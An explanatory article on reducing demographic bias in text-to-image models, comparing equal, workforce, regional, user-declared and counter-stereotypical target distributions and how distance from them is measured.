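# Neutral and counter-stereotypical approaches to reducing bias in generative models

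## What the two approaches try to achieve

Generative models produce images or text from a written prompt. Many prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", mention a person without stating their gender, race or age. These are *open prompts*. A picture still has to show somebody, so the model fills in whatever the user left out. The *output distribution* is the share of each group among the people in the results when a user sends the same open prompt a few hundred times.

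For many occupations those shares are lopsided, often more so than in the occupation itself. Developers who want to change them need a *target distribution*, the shares they want instead. *Neutral mitigation* corrects the outputs toward a distribution meant to favour no group, which can mean equal shares or the shares in real-world statistics. *Counter-stereotypical mitigation* pushes the outputs against the stereotype, either as the final aim or as a way to reach neutrality.

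Suppose that men make up 70% of the workers in a hypothetical occupation, but a model depicts men 90% of the time when given an open prompt about it. A developer could aim for 50% men to represent men and women equally, 70% to match the workforce, or a lower share, such as 30%, to push against the stereotype.

Most published numbers of this kind concern occupations and gender. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers. Of these, 32 dealt with gender, 23 of those also dealt with occupations, and only six papers looked beyond two genders. "Gender" here means the gender that software or a human rater perceives in a picture.

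The skew first drew attention in older systems. Wan and colleagues recount that an early version of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators, drew more than 80% of "inmates" with dark skin, while people of color made up less than half of US prisoners. In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 69% men and 81% light-skinned people from prompts without gender or ethnicity words. The skew persisted in later versions. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four Stable Diffusion generations and counted 76.4% men overall. The share rose to 81.0% in the third generation and fell to 70.1% in the fourth. Those are older open models too, and some newer text models over-represent women instead.

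### From an open prompt to a picture

Most image generators in this research are diffusion models. In training, software takes a captioned picture, adds random noise to it, and has a neural network predict the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. In the notation of *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the noisy picture at step *t* is

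$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as the noise takes over. Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise, and at each step the network removes a little of it, steered by the prompt, until a picture remains.

The starting noise comes from a random seed, and a different seed gives a different person. In an example from *Debias Anything* (2026), Stable Diffusion 1.5 used six seeds to draw the face of a doctor and produced five men and one woman. For a firefighter, it produced six men. Language models also rely on chance, sampling each next word, or piece of a word, from a learned probability distribution that depends on the text so far. This is how a nurse in a story becomes "she" or "he".

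The skew is in the distribution of outputs, so a single picture of a male doctor is not evidence of it. Small batches do make it visible, though. If the model shows men in 90% of pictures, a user who asks for ten pictures of the invented occupation has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no women. If the model matched the workforce share of 70%, that chance would be about 3%.

### Why the output can be more skewed than the world

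The model arrived at 90% without anyone specifying that figure, after learning from web pictures that were already somewhat skewed. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared Google Images results for 685 occupations with US labor statistics, on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). The workforce averaged 0.08 and the images 0.15, or roughly 54% and 57.5% men. Text from Google News did not lean toward either gender for the same occupations. A shift of the size found in the images would raise the invented occupation's share of men from 70% to 73 or 74%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

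Filtering training data can widen the gender gap in a model's images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the prompt "a ceo" produced more men than women before the company filtered the data for its 2022 image generator, and almost only men afterwards. OpenAI hypothesized that the original data showed women more often in sexualized contexts, so a filter against such pictures removed more women than men. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* fits that explanation, since it reports that loosening the filters reduced the bias against generating women.

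Captions matter more than one might expect. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with the pictures it had learned from. For each occupation they computed

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where *G* is the percentage of women among generated pictures and *T* the percentage among training pictures. Engineers went from 25% women in training to 10% in the output, so *A* is 40 − 25, or 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

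But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in the data but only 30% of the male ones. Among engineers, women made up 40% of the pictures whose captions had a gender word and 10% of the rest. An open prompt has no gender word, so it resembles the second group, and the model also returned 10% women. When Seshadri and colleagues excluded captions with gender words, average amplification fell to 8.66 points. It fell to 4.35 when they also chose captions worded like the prompts, and to 0.68 when they used the training captions as prompts.

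By this explanation, the model mostly reproduces the part of its training data that doesn't mention gender. The explanation is incomplete because one of the four prompts, "a portrait photo of", still showed 8.72 points of amplification after both adjustments. The amplification also still matters to users, many of whom type short, open prompts.

The last push comes at the moment of generation. Image generators usually apply *guidance*, a technique that strengthens the hold of the prompt. In the common version the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, write the distribution that guidance aims at as

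$$p^{w}(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^{w}$$

where *x* is the picture, *y* the prompt and *w* the guidance scale. With *w* = 1 there is no exaggeration.

Suppose that the empty prompt gives men and women equally often, that the prompt for the invented occupation gives 70% men at *w* = 1, and that the pictures differ only in gender. The odds of a man are then 7 to 3. Guidance raises those odds to the power *w*, so a scale of about 2.6 increases them to 9 to 1, or 90% men.

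Real pictures differ in far more than gender, and the measured shifts, though still large, are smaller than this arithmetic would give. On FLUX.2, a recent open model, Kim and colleagues found that stronger guidance increased the men's majority in 96.2% of the prompts for occupations where most US workers are men. The average increase in those cases was 18.2 points. For occupations where most workers are women, it increased the women's majority in only 39.6% of prompts. They attribute this difference to guidance subtracting the lean toward women in FLUX.2's empty-prompt distribution. The paper that introduced this kind of guidance, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), had already raised the question of whether the loss of diversity was acceptable.

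Other settings also change the figure. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) changed only the number of denoising steps in one trained Stable Diffusion model, and the share of stereotypical pictures of lawyers ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. With weak guidance, a smaller model they trained on faces produced less skewed output than its training data. Deeper networks produce the majority group more often than shallow ones, according to *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025). A figure such as 90% therefore depends on the model, its settings and the wording of the prompt.

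Roos and colleagues also warn that "amplification" presupposes a baseline, and researchers differ on whether that baseline is the training data or the world. A model can accurately reproduce the imbalances in its training data and still exaggerate those in the workforce.

### One occupation, three targets

The meanings of "neutral" and "counter-stereotypical" also depend on a baseline. Kim and colleagues define bias as the output share minus the target share, where the target can be uniform or taken from data. Every possible result for the invented occupation therefore has two different readings, one for each target.

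| Share of men in the output | Measured from equal shares (50%) | Measured from the workforce (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (uncorrected) | 40 points toward the stereotype | 20 points toward the stereotype |
| 70% | 20 points toward the stereotype | neutral |
| 50% | neutral | 20 points against the stereotype |
| 30% | 20 points against the stereotype | 40 points against the stereotype |

The third row causes most of the confusion, because a developer who aims for 50% can call the result neutral, while a critic who takes the workforce as the standard can call the same pictures counter-stereotypical. The 70% row is also ambiguous, because a result that matches the workforce still leans toward the stereotype by the standard of equal shares. Only 30% is counter-stereotypical by both standards.

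Researchers compare generated images with both equal shares of men and women and actual workforce shares, sometimes using the same images. Gupta and Brown found that 97–100% of generated programmers were men, which is 47 to 50 percentage points above an equal share and 19 to 22 points above the 78% share of men among US programmers. The choice of standard hardly matters for scientists, because the US workforce category is 48% women, close to an equal share, while the models drew 1–18% women.

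Workforce figures also depend on the country and on how occupations are grouped. The 46% share of women that Gupta and Brown used for "cleaner" combines janitors (about 29% women) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%). *The Digital Mirror* (2025) grouped occupations using Finnish statistics and notes that some would fall into a different group in another country.

In the invented occupation, the model errs toward the stereotype, but real models do not always do so. US social workers are 82% women, yet Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicted them as women only 22% of the time. Correcting that model toward either neutral standard means adding women, which moves it toward the stereotype, while a counter-stereotypical target of 30% women would require little correction. Across historically female occupations, men appeared in 57.6% of the pictures that Gupta and Brown generated.

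Such reversals vary from model to model. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that, across 13 models that handle both text and images, the generators exaggerated male stereotypes but matched labor statistics on female ones. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that five open models generally defaulted to men unless the prompt was stereotypically feminine. A developer has to check the direction of the skew in each case before deciding what would counter it.

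All of these figures measure *representation*, which is how often a group appears. *Portrayal* is how its members are described or shown, and it can stay skewed when the counts are even. The invented model could reach 50% women and still show every woman as a trainee. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women were represented as younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and in nine language models, although the US workforce shows no systematic age difference between them. When ChatGPT wrote résumés, the women in them were younger and less experienced than the men.

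### A tilted result and a tilted method

People often confuse two projects that are both called counter-stereotypical. In one, the developer wants men to make up 30% of the people the model generates for an invented occupation, and wants the share to stay there. In the other, the developer wants 50% and trains the model on pictures of women to reach it.

The second developer relies on *counter-stereotypical examples*, individual outputs or training items that contradict a stereotype, such as a male nurse. Roos and colleagues call them "bias-conflicting". The uncorrected model already produces about ten of them in every hundred pictures. To make them more common, developers often use *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset or with a new objective.

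Suppose a model simply copied the shares in its data, and the data held 900 pictures of men in the occupation and 100 of women. A neutral approach would add 800 pictures of women, bringing the output to 50% men. A counter-stereotypical approach could add 2,000, bringing it to 30% men. Both approaches add only pictures of women, but they differ in how many.

Actual fine-tuning is much less predictable. Esposito and colleagues wanted balanced skin tones and tried, among other things, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 11,900 pictures of dark-skinned people only. The share of dark-skinned people in the output went from 18% to 81%. This is *overshoot*, a correction that passes its target and leaves a skew in the opposite direction. A mixed set with equal parts of light, medium and dark skin came much closer, at 39%, 26% and 34%. (The skin-tone labels are rough, because the software that assigned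 them agreed with human labels only 63.4% of the time.)

Training on balanced data can also overshoot. The team's full training set had about as many men as women, and when its captions omitted gender and ethnicity, the share of women in the output rose from 31% to 61%. When the captions included those words, it reached 47%. Whether a result counts as overshoot depends on the developer's target, since an output with 30% men misses a target of 50% but meets a target of 30%.

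Prompts can be used for the same two aims. A *diversity instruction* is text requesting varied people, added to the user's prompt or to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). It can specify an even mix or a majority of women. It can also affect requests where it is inappropriate, as happened with Google's Gemini in 2024.

Sometimes a method shifts a prompt in the opposite direction from the change it produces in the pictures. Kim and colleagues shifted the empty prompt toward the word "male" to stop guidance from adding men. Guidance subtracts the empty-prompt prediction, so a more masculine empty prompt leaves more women in the final pictures.

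## Choosing the target: equal shares, real-world shares or a push against the stereotype

The same pictures can count as neutral or tilted depending on the target, but researchers seldom explain why they chose theirs. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from 2022 to 2025 in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and called the targets in them "largely undefended". *FairGen* (2025) presents a way to steer a diffusion model toward any distribution, and explicitly leaves open which distribution is fair.

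That is a reasonable division of labour for an engineering paper, but the choice makes a large difference. In the invented occupation, where 70% of workers are men and the uncorrected model shows 90%, the candidates look like this:

| Target | Share of men in the pictures | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | Neither gender should be the default person |
| Workforce or population shares | 70%, or about 50% | Pictures should match the world as it is |
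| Shares of the user's region | The local figure, say 60% | Users want to see the people around them |
| Shares the user declares | Any | Whoever requests the pictures should decide |
| Shares tilted against the stereotype | Under 50%, say 30% | Pictures should make up for exclusion or correct false beliefs |

### How surveys sort the definitions

Smith and colleagues sort definitions of fairness into three families. They call equal shares "demographic parity" and real-world shares "proportional representation". The third, "performance parity", means that the model draws every group equally well and follows prompts about each group equally closely, so it sets no target shares.

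They also separate "target fairness", where researchers name an ideal and measure the distance to it, from "threshold fairness", where researchers also state how much distance is acceptable. Much of the research covers only target fairness. For example, a team can report that its method reduced the share of men in an occupation from 90% to 62% and call that fairer without saying whether 62% is acceptable.

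In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) instead divide the field into proportional, uniform and substantive equality. Substantive equality here means deliberately over-representing a group that is rare in the occupation. Smith and colleagues have no category for it, although Richter and Uhl worked on both papers. The omission makes sense because Richter and colleagues found that researchers discuss the idea as a political measure but have not adopted it as a standard for generated images.

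Equal shares dominate in practice. Wan and colleagues found that most studies that classify the people in pictures score them by parity. According to the survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), most fairness work follows the definition that Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, adopted:

$$P(x, y=1 \mid a=1) = P(x, y=1 \mid a=0)$$

Here *x* is a picture, *y* = 1 means that it has a label such as "firefighter", and *a* is a protected attribute such as gender. The formula means that a picture of a woman is as likely to show a firefighter as a picture of a man is.

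This doesn't guarantee equal shares, because by Bayes' rule the share of women among the firefighters then equals their share of the whole collection, which is 50% only if the collection is balanced. Friedrich and colleagues get equal shares by also giving every value of the attribute the same probability. This extra step makes little difference with two genders but a large one with groups of very different sizes.

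### Is a picture a claim, a sample or a proposal?

Some of the disagreement about targets is really about what a generated picture is. Suppose someone types "a firefighter" and gets a woman.

One view treats the output as a claim about who firefighters are, which can be false. Richter and colleagues borrow a distinction from Owain Evans and co-authors, who call a system truthful when its output matches external facts and honest when its output matches what it has learned internally. By these definitions, a truthful model would match workforce shares, while an honest one would keep the 90% if that is what it learned.

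Another view treats the output as a sample. This fits how generative models work, since they "attempt to match the distribution of their training data", as OpenAI puts it. But that data reflects what people happened to post and caption, and hardly anyone who types "a firefighter" is asking for a sample of that. If the user expects a sample of actual firefighters, workforce shares are again the natural target.

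The output could also be a proposal, one possible picture for a poster or a story. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues note in *Stable Bias* (2023) that common definitions of diversity rest on the social categories of living people, which fit synthetic figures poorly. A generated picture of a woman firefighter doesn't misrepresent any real firefighter. If pictures are proposals, they don't have to match real-world shares, and equal or counter-stereotypical shares need no more justification than the casting of a film.

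The right view depends on how the pictures are used. One picture of a female firefighter can't be false, because female firefighters exist. But if a teacher generates a hundred pictures to show a class what the fire service looks like, the set is much closer to a claim about who firefighters are. The charge of misinformation therefore applies to the pattern across many pictures, and the developer usually doesn't know whether a user will see that pattern or only one picture.

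### Equal shares, and the trouble with counting groups

The best argument for equal shares is that an open prompt gives no reason to favour anyone. Friedrich and colleagues describe fairness, roughly, as the absence of any tendency to favour a person because of some attribute. Developers can also use equal shares where no statistics exist, as with the prompt "a smiling person". The premise is that appearing in pictures is a good in itself, which developers should divide evenly between groups.

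Smith and colleagues object that choosing equal shares as the target is a value claim that needs a defence. The target ignores base rates, and a model can reach 50/50 and still serve one group badly.

Equal shares also depend on which categories the developer counts. With four categories, White, Black, Asian and Other, each gets 25% of the pictures. If the developer splits Asian into East, South and Southeast Asian, each of the six categories gets 16.7%, and Asian people go from a quarter of the pictures to half. Adding a third gender category would likewise reduce men and women from 50% to 33% each. And if the developer balances gender and skin tone separately, all the dark-skinned people could still be men.

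*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) supports equal representation of men and women, who are about equally numerous. It questions whether equal numbers make sense for same-sex and different-sex couples, or for transgender and cisgender people, and argues that equal rights don't require equal representation.

The reply is sensible, but it means equal shares are no longer the principle. If 50% women is right because women are half of humanity, the target is population shares, which happen to be even for gender. The disagreement between "equal" and "real-world" shares is then about which population to use, everyone or only the people who do the job.

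Aiming for parity can also change traits the user specified. In an example from *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023), a tool for comparing the demographics of generated pictures, a user wanted pictures of children in science and engineering. The parity option evened out age along with race and gender, and one of the five children became an older woman.

### Workforce and population shares

Someone who asks for a nurse presumably wants something like an actual nurse. Matching workforce shares provides that and removes the model's exaggeration, the hardest part of the skew to defend. Kay, Matuszek and Munson called this the "reality model" in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). They found that Google's image search results were already fairly close to the workforce, and they expected the correction to reduce perceived quality only slightly.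 Image generators would need a larger correction. Smith and colleagues cite an audit by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures.

Matching real-world shares assumes that the existing workforce is a fair baseline, and the obvious objection is that exclusion helped to produce it. If employers kept women out of the invented occupation for decades, the 70% share is partly a result of that exclusion. A model that matches it continues to present that share as normal to people who are choosing a career.

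Defenders of real-world shares can answer that depicting an imbalance doesn't endorse it. They can add that showing groups in equal shares doesn't open jobs to anyone, and that people need to know about a gap before they can object to it. This is a good answer for pictures meant to inform, such as those in a textbook chapter on the labour market, but a weaker one for a recruitment poster, whose purpose is to change who applies.

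The case for matching real-world shares is weaker still when the available statistics measure something other than the category in the prompt. Figures for "thief" come from arrests or convictions, which partly depend on whom the police pursue. The early Stable Diffusion model that exaggerated the share of dark-skinned inmates would have been more accurate if it had matched the US prison population, but its pictures would still have reflected any unfairness in who was imprisoned.

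Population shares avoid part of this problem, because employers and courts don't decide who is in the population. OpenAI chose this kind of target for DALL·E 2 in July 2022, when *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to make pictures "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population" for prompts such as "firefighter" that don't specify race or gender.

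Firefighters are not a cross-section of the world's population, so images that match that population may misrepresent firefighters. OpenAI's evidence was that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This measures variety, so equal shares, or even shares tilted against the stereotype, could have scored just as well.

### The user's own region

A worldwide ethnic mix can look wrong almost everywhere. The mix that suits "a family at dinner" in Lagos does not suit Osaka, and a global average suits neither. Friedrich and colleagues mention using occupation statistics from the user's own country. Slides from Adobe (2024), which makes the image generator Firefly, list "customized debiasing strategies for different regions". In *Bias in human images prompt* (2024), a thread on Adobe's user forum, a community manager confirmed that Firefly took a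 user's apparent location into account.

This target assumes that people want pictures of those around them, and that the software can tell who those are. A user in Singapore started the thread after getting only pictures of what they called the local ethnicity and finding no option for a multi-ethnic group. In another thread, *Regional bias in images*, someone wrote "I live in Turkey not in United Arab Emirates" and called the pictures unusable. A few complaints don't show how common the problem was, but they do show how a region's majority can become the new default, even though other groups live there too.

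Location is also a poor guide to audience, since a designer in Turkey may have a client in Brazil. The community manager replied that users could override the regional setting by describing the people they wanted. That would answer most of the objection if it worked reliably, but the user in Turkey said they had already asked for European people and it hadn't worked. A regional default is a defensible guess when the developer knows nothing else, provided that an explicit request overrides it.

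### Shares the user declares

People reasonably disagree about all of these targets, so Nizam and Davis (2026) conclude in *Who Defines Fairness?* that a developer should make the choice explicit and open to inspection. Their system lets the user pick equal shares, regional or global statistics, or their own numbers, and records the target and its sources. Friedrich and colleagues also leave the decision to users, and say they do not argue for any specific proportion.

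One objection to letting the person typing the prompt choose the target is that the people who will see the pictures and the groups that appear in them have no say. A user could set the target at 100% men. Nizam and Davis accept that their method doesn't prevent biased targets, and Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that people could use theirs to increase a bias.

The best reply is that a declared target of 100% is at least on record, though that helps only if somebody reads it. The Stable Diffusion models that Gupta and Brown tested drew almost only male programmers without anybody having declared that as a target.

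The audit can calculate the distance to a skin-tone target but not to a racial one, because Nizam and Davis choose not to infer race from images and measure skin tone instead. In one example, the language model in their system proposed a target for doctors of 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% Other. For a racial target like this, they can report only the direction in which skin tones moved.

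Systems that let users declare a target still need a default, because many users will never set a target. For their experiments, Nizam and Davis chose global statistics as the default where these were available, and equal shares of six skin types otherwise.

### Tilting against the stereotype

Friedrich and colleagues give several reasons someone might want to go beyond equal shares. Temporarily over-representing a group, for instance in advertisements, could draw attention to discrimination against it. Gradual changes could get people used to new proportions. Pictures of men and women in jobs where they are rare could encourage young people to follow their interests.

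Richter and colleagues also quote Philipp Hacker, Sandra Wachter and their co-authors, who write on law and AI and ask for more diversity than current models often offer. Richter and colleagues think this might imply a kind of affirmative action, but it need not, since reducing the share of men in the invented occupation from 90% to 70% would already increase diversity.

They cite two defences of affirmative action as a philosophical basis. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that it compensates people for past and present exclusion from workplaces, and Thomas Nagel argues that it can serve the common good without injustice.

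Thomson's argument applies poorly to pictures because preferential hiring gives a job to a real person, but the woman in a generated picture doesn't exist. Nagel's argument applies better because it depends on consequences, such as whether more girls consider the occupation. But good consequences may not require going beyond equal shares. In the survey experiments of *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), seeing sets of pictures with equal numbers of men and women reduced participants' bias compared with seeing no pictures.

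Critics can call a counter-stereotypical tilt misinformation. If the pictures are meant to describe the workforce, showing 30% men is less accurate than the uncorrected 90%. Defenders can reply that the pictures are proposals, but that defense works only for uses where viewers see them as proposals.

A second objection is paternalism. Richter and colleagues warn that systems that depart from users' sense of what is appropriate may nudge them away from their own standards, and that trying to educate users may backfire. The usual reply is that every default steers people, including the uncorrected one. Kay and colleagues make a similar point about search engines, whose designers already shape how men and women appear, whether they mean to or not.

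That reply shows that leaving the model alone is not neutral, but it doesn't justify steering users toward a goal without telling them. Richter and colleagues ask designers who depart from users' expectations to state their value judgments openly. If developers do this and let users turn the adjustment off, little of the charge remains.

Tilted pictures might also hide discrimination. An employer with 5% women on its staff could fill its careers page with generated women, and a visitor might conclude that the discrimination had ended. Friedrich and colleagues instead expect over-representation to promote awareness. Either can happen, depending on whether the viewer knows the real figure and can notice the contrast. Tilted pictures therefore expose discrimination most reliably when the real figure appears beside them. The same is true of equal shares, which also show more women than the employer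 has.

### A toy model of compensation

A more precise argument for tilting applies when people already exaggerate how male an occupation is. Pictures that overrepresent women might then correct their beliefs, which would directly answer the charge of misinformation.

A toy model with invented numbers shows when this could work. A viewer believes that men make up a share *P* of the occupation. After seeing pictures in which men make up a share *q*, the viewer's belief becomes

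$$B = (1-w)P + wq$$

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the pictures carry. If the true share is *T*, the pictures that produce a correct belief have

$$q = P - \frac{P-T}{w}$$

Suppose the viewer believes that 80% of workers in an occupation are men, the true share is 70%, and *w* is 0.2. Then *q* is 0.80 − 0.10/0.2, or 30% men. Equal shares would lower the belief to 74% and workforce shares would lower it to 78%, so in this case only the counter-stereotypical target brings it to the true 70%.

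With *w* = 0.05, the formula gives *q* = −1.2, which is impossible. Even pictures showing only women would lower the belief only to 76%. For these values of *P* and *T*, the method can work only if *w* is at least 0.125.

A study by Kay and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the real weight. They asked people what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, they showed them search results with altered gender shares and asked again. In the equation that best predicted the second answer, the share in the search results had a weight of 0.07 and the person's earlier estimate a weight of 0.80. That equation also has a constant, so it differs from the toy model, but 0.07 is well below 0.125. With a weight of 0.07, a set showing only women would move the toy viewer from 80% to 74.4%.

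People see pictures more than once, however, and Kay and colleagues suggest that long exposure might shift perceptions further. If the toy viewer keeps seeing the same share, the belief after *n* rounds is

$$B_n = q + (1-w)^n(P-q)$$

With *w* = 0.05 and pictures showing 30% men, the viewer's belief passes the true 70% in the fifth round. By the twentieth round it has fallen to 48%, further from the truth than at the start, and is still heading toward 30%. Pictures that match the workforce work more slowly, bringing the belief to 73.6% after twenty rounds, but they never push it past the truth. The compensation argument therefore supports a temporary tilt, provided someone ends it, and workforce shares after that.

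The model assumes that the developer knows *P*, *T* and *w*, that *w* stays the same however surprising the pictures are, and that the viewer sees the whole mix and doesn't discount it for being tilted. It also covers only beliefs about numbers, so it can't show whether a tilt would change anyone's ambitions.

The most doubtful assumption behind compensation is that everyone starts with the same exaggerated belief. With *w* = 0.2, a viewer who correctly believes the share is 70% would move to 62% after one round of pictures showing 30%. Kay and colleagues found that people's initial estimates tracked the real proportions quite well. Richter and colleagues' participants estimated on average that 80% of CEOs are men, while the real figure for Fortune 500 companies is about 90%. If Fortune 500 CEOs are the relevant group, compensating for that error would mean showing more men.

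### Which target people prefer

Richter and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 719 US participants representative by age, sex and ethnicity. The participants first estimated the gender split among CEOs, firefighters, nurses, "kindergartners" (evidently kindergarten teachers), thieves and terrorists, and answered nine unrelated questions meant to disguise the purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images for one of these categories, each showing ten people, of whom zero to ten were women, and said which mix was appropriate.

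The most common pattern, at 26% of responses, was an exact match with the participant's own estimate. Only 5% chose equal numbers, and 12% wanted the usual majority to become the minority. Another 14% wanted only the typical gender, even though they believed the other gender was present too. These participants may have wanted a textbook example of the category rather than a claim, a sample or a proposal.

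The 26% is probably too low, because many others differed from their own estimate by just one person in ten and may have forgotten their earlier answer. Neither participants' gender nor their score on a scale of sexist attitudes made a significant difference.

On average, then, users wanted pictures to match reality as they saw it. However, adding up the response patterns for CEOs shows that 64% of participants wanted fewer men than they believed there were: 43% still wanted a male majority, 5% an even split and 16% a female majority. Forgetfulness can't easily explain this, because only 12% wanted more men than they believed there were. For nurses, half wanted a less female picture than their own estimate. For firefighters, 28% wanted fewer men and 37% wanted more. Many people seem to accept a partial correction for some occupations, a preference that none of the standard definitions describes.

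Kay and colleagues had found a similar preference for the familiar in image search. They showed people sets of eight search results with different gender mixes and asked how well each set matched the occupation. People gave higher ratings to sets with more men for male-dominated occupations and to sets with more women for female-dominated ones. Male and female participants did not differ significantly.

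Preferences look less settled in interviews. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025), 17 people compared ordinary generated images with images from prompts rewritten to avoid stereotypes. Across 153 comparisons, participants preferred the image from the rewritten prompt 47% of the time and the original 43%, and were undecided in the rest. With so few people, that is close to a tie. The rewriting also changed clothes and settings as well as who appeared.

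One participant first said that the stereotyped pictures of "a beautiful person" matched expectations, but preferred the more varied set after seeing it. Richter and colleagues also suggest that people might change their answers if they thought about the principles behind the options. A survey of first reactions is therefore weak grounds for setting a permanent target.

In all three studies, people took part as viewers or users. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) instead collected ratings from members of the groups depicted, in three disability communities across the Global North and South. Scoring models built for each community agreed with its members' ratings significantly better than widely used image metrics did. The ratings concern how the pictures represent people, which a target set only in percentages leaves out.

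## Measuring how far outputs are from the target

Checking a model against a target takes five steps:

1. Write a set of open prompts.
2. Generate many outputs for each prompt, with a new random seed every time.
3. Label the perceived group of the person in each output.
4. Compute each group's share, prompt by prompt.
5. Compare those shares with the target.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* They took 100 words for professions, personality traits, activities, objects and places, and put each into a prompt such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". The words "one real" were meant to prevent crowds and stick figures. Three open models each generated 20 images per prompt, and two people labelled all 6,000 images by hand.

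*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) found that the gender shares in Stable Diffusion's outputs changed markedly when "a person" in the prompt was replaced with "one person", "an individual" or "a human being". A developer should therefore test several wordings and use the same ones before and after a correction.

The prompts are also worth checking to make sure they are open. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts meant to leave a trait unstated and showed them one at a time to four language models. Depending on the model, 74% to 89% of the prompts passed as neutral.

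### Labels and their errors

In a story, a pronoun usually settles the character's gender. Pictures are harder. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, an audit from 2023, relied on people: its authors paid three crowd workers to label each picture, kept any label that at least two of them chose, and discarded the picture if all three disagreed. Larger studies use software, whose accuracy depends heavily on the trait. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, compared several programs with human labels on 1,000 generated pictures:

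| Labelling software | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, which matches pictures with text | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| InternVL, a newer model of that kind | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL after fine-tuning on labelled faces | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

These figures measure agreement with the annotators, since a generated person has no actual race or age. Luo and colleagues also used only two genders and four racial categories. They left out Hispanic and Latino people because they saw no way to identify them by sight without relying on stereotypes.

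Even a small error rate can distort the result. Let *p* be the true share of men in the pictures, and let $\alpha_m$ and $\alpha_w$ be the probabilities that the software labels a man and a woman correctly. In the statistical model of Teo and colleagues, the expected measured share is

$$\hat{p} = p\,\alpha_m + (1-p)(1-\alpha_w)$$

For the invented occupation, the uncorrected model draws 90% men. If the software identifies gender correctly 97% of the time for both men and women, it reports 87.6% men. Equal error rates pull every measurement toward 50%, so a skewed model looks slightly less skewed than it is. Unequal error rates can make balanced outputs look skewed. If the software recognises 99% of the men but only 90% of the women, it reports 54.5% men for a balanced set of pictures.

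A developer who knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true share:

$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - (1-\alpha_w)}{\alpha_m + \alpha_w - 1}$$

Teo and colleagues built a correction method on this model. They tested it on faces from StyleGAN2, an older image generator, using labelling software that was about 97% accurate. The uncorrected estimate was off by 4.98% of the true share, and their method reduced the error to 0.62%. They cite three earlier papers on fairer generators that reported improvements of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, all smaller than the uncorrected error. The method works only if the labelling software's error rates are measured on pictures similar to the generated ones.

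Lyu and colleagues' annotators couldn't determine a gender in 12.48% of their pictures, because the picture showed several people, nobody, or someone whose face was hidden. Software often assigns a gender anyway. One version of CLIP avoids this by discarding uncertain cases, but it also discarded 80.9% of the clear pictures and overestimated one model's bias by 26.95%. Lyu and colleagues got within 0.47% to 1.23% of the human result by using face detection to remove unusable pictures before CLIP labelled the rest.

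Dai and colleagues had two AI models label the same pictures as showing the stereotype, its opposite or neither. One model labelled 52.5% of the pictures as showing the stereotype and the other only 37.0%, because the second model answered "neither" more often. The models chose opposite labels for just 0.8% of the pictures. Among the pictures that each model assigned to one side, the stereotype's share was 91% for both. A report should therefore give the share of pictures labelled "neither" next to the group shares.

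In Dai and colleagues' tests of nationality, disability, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status, both labelling models marked more than 70% of the pictures from open prompts as "neither". A low rate of visible stereotypes is not evidence of fairness for these traits, because the trait can't be read from those pictures.

### How many outputs are enough

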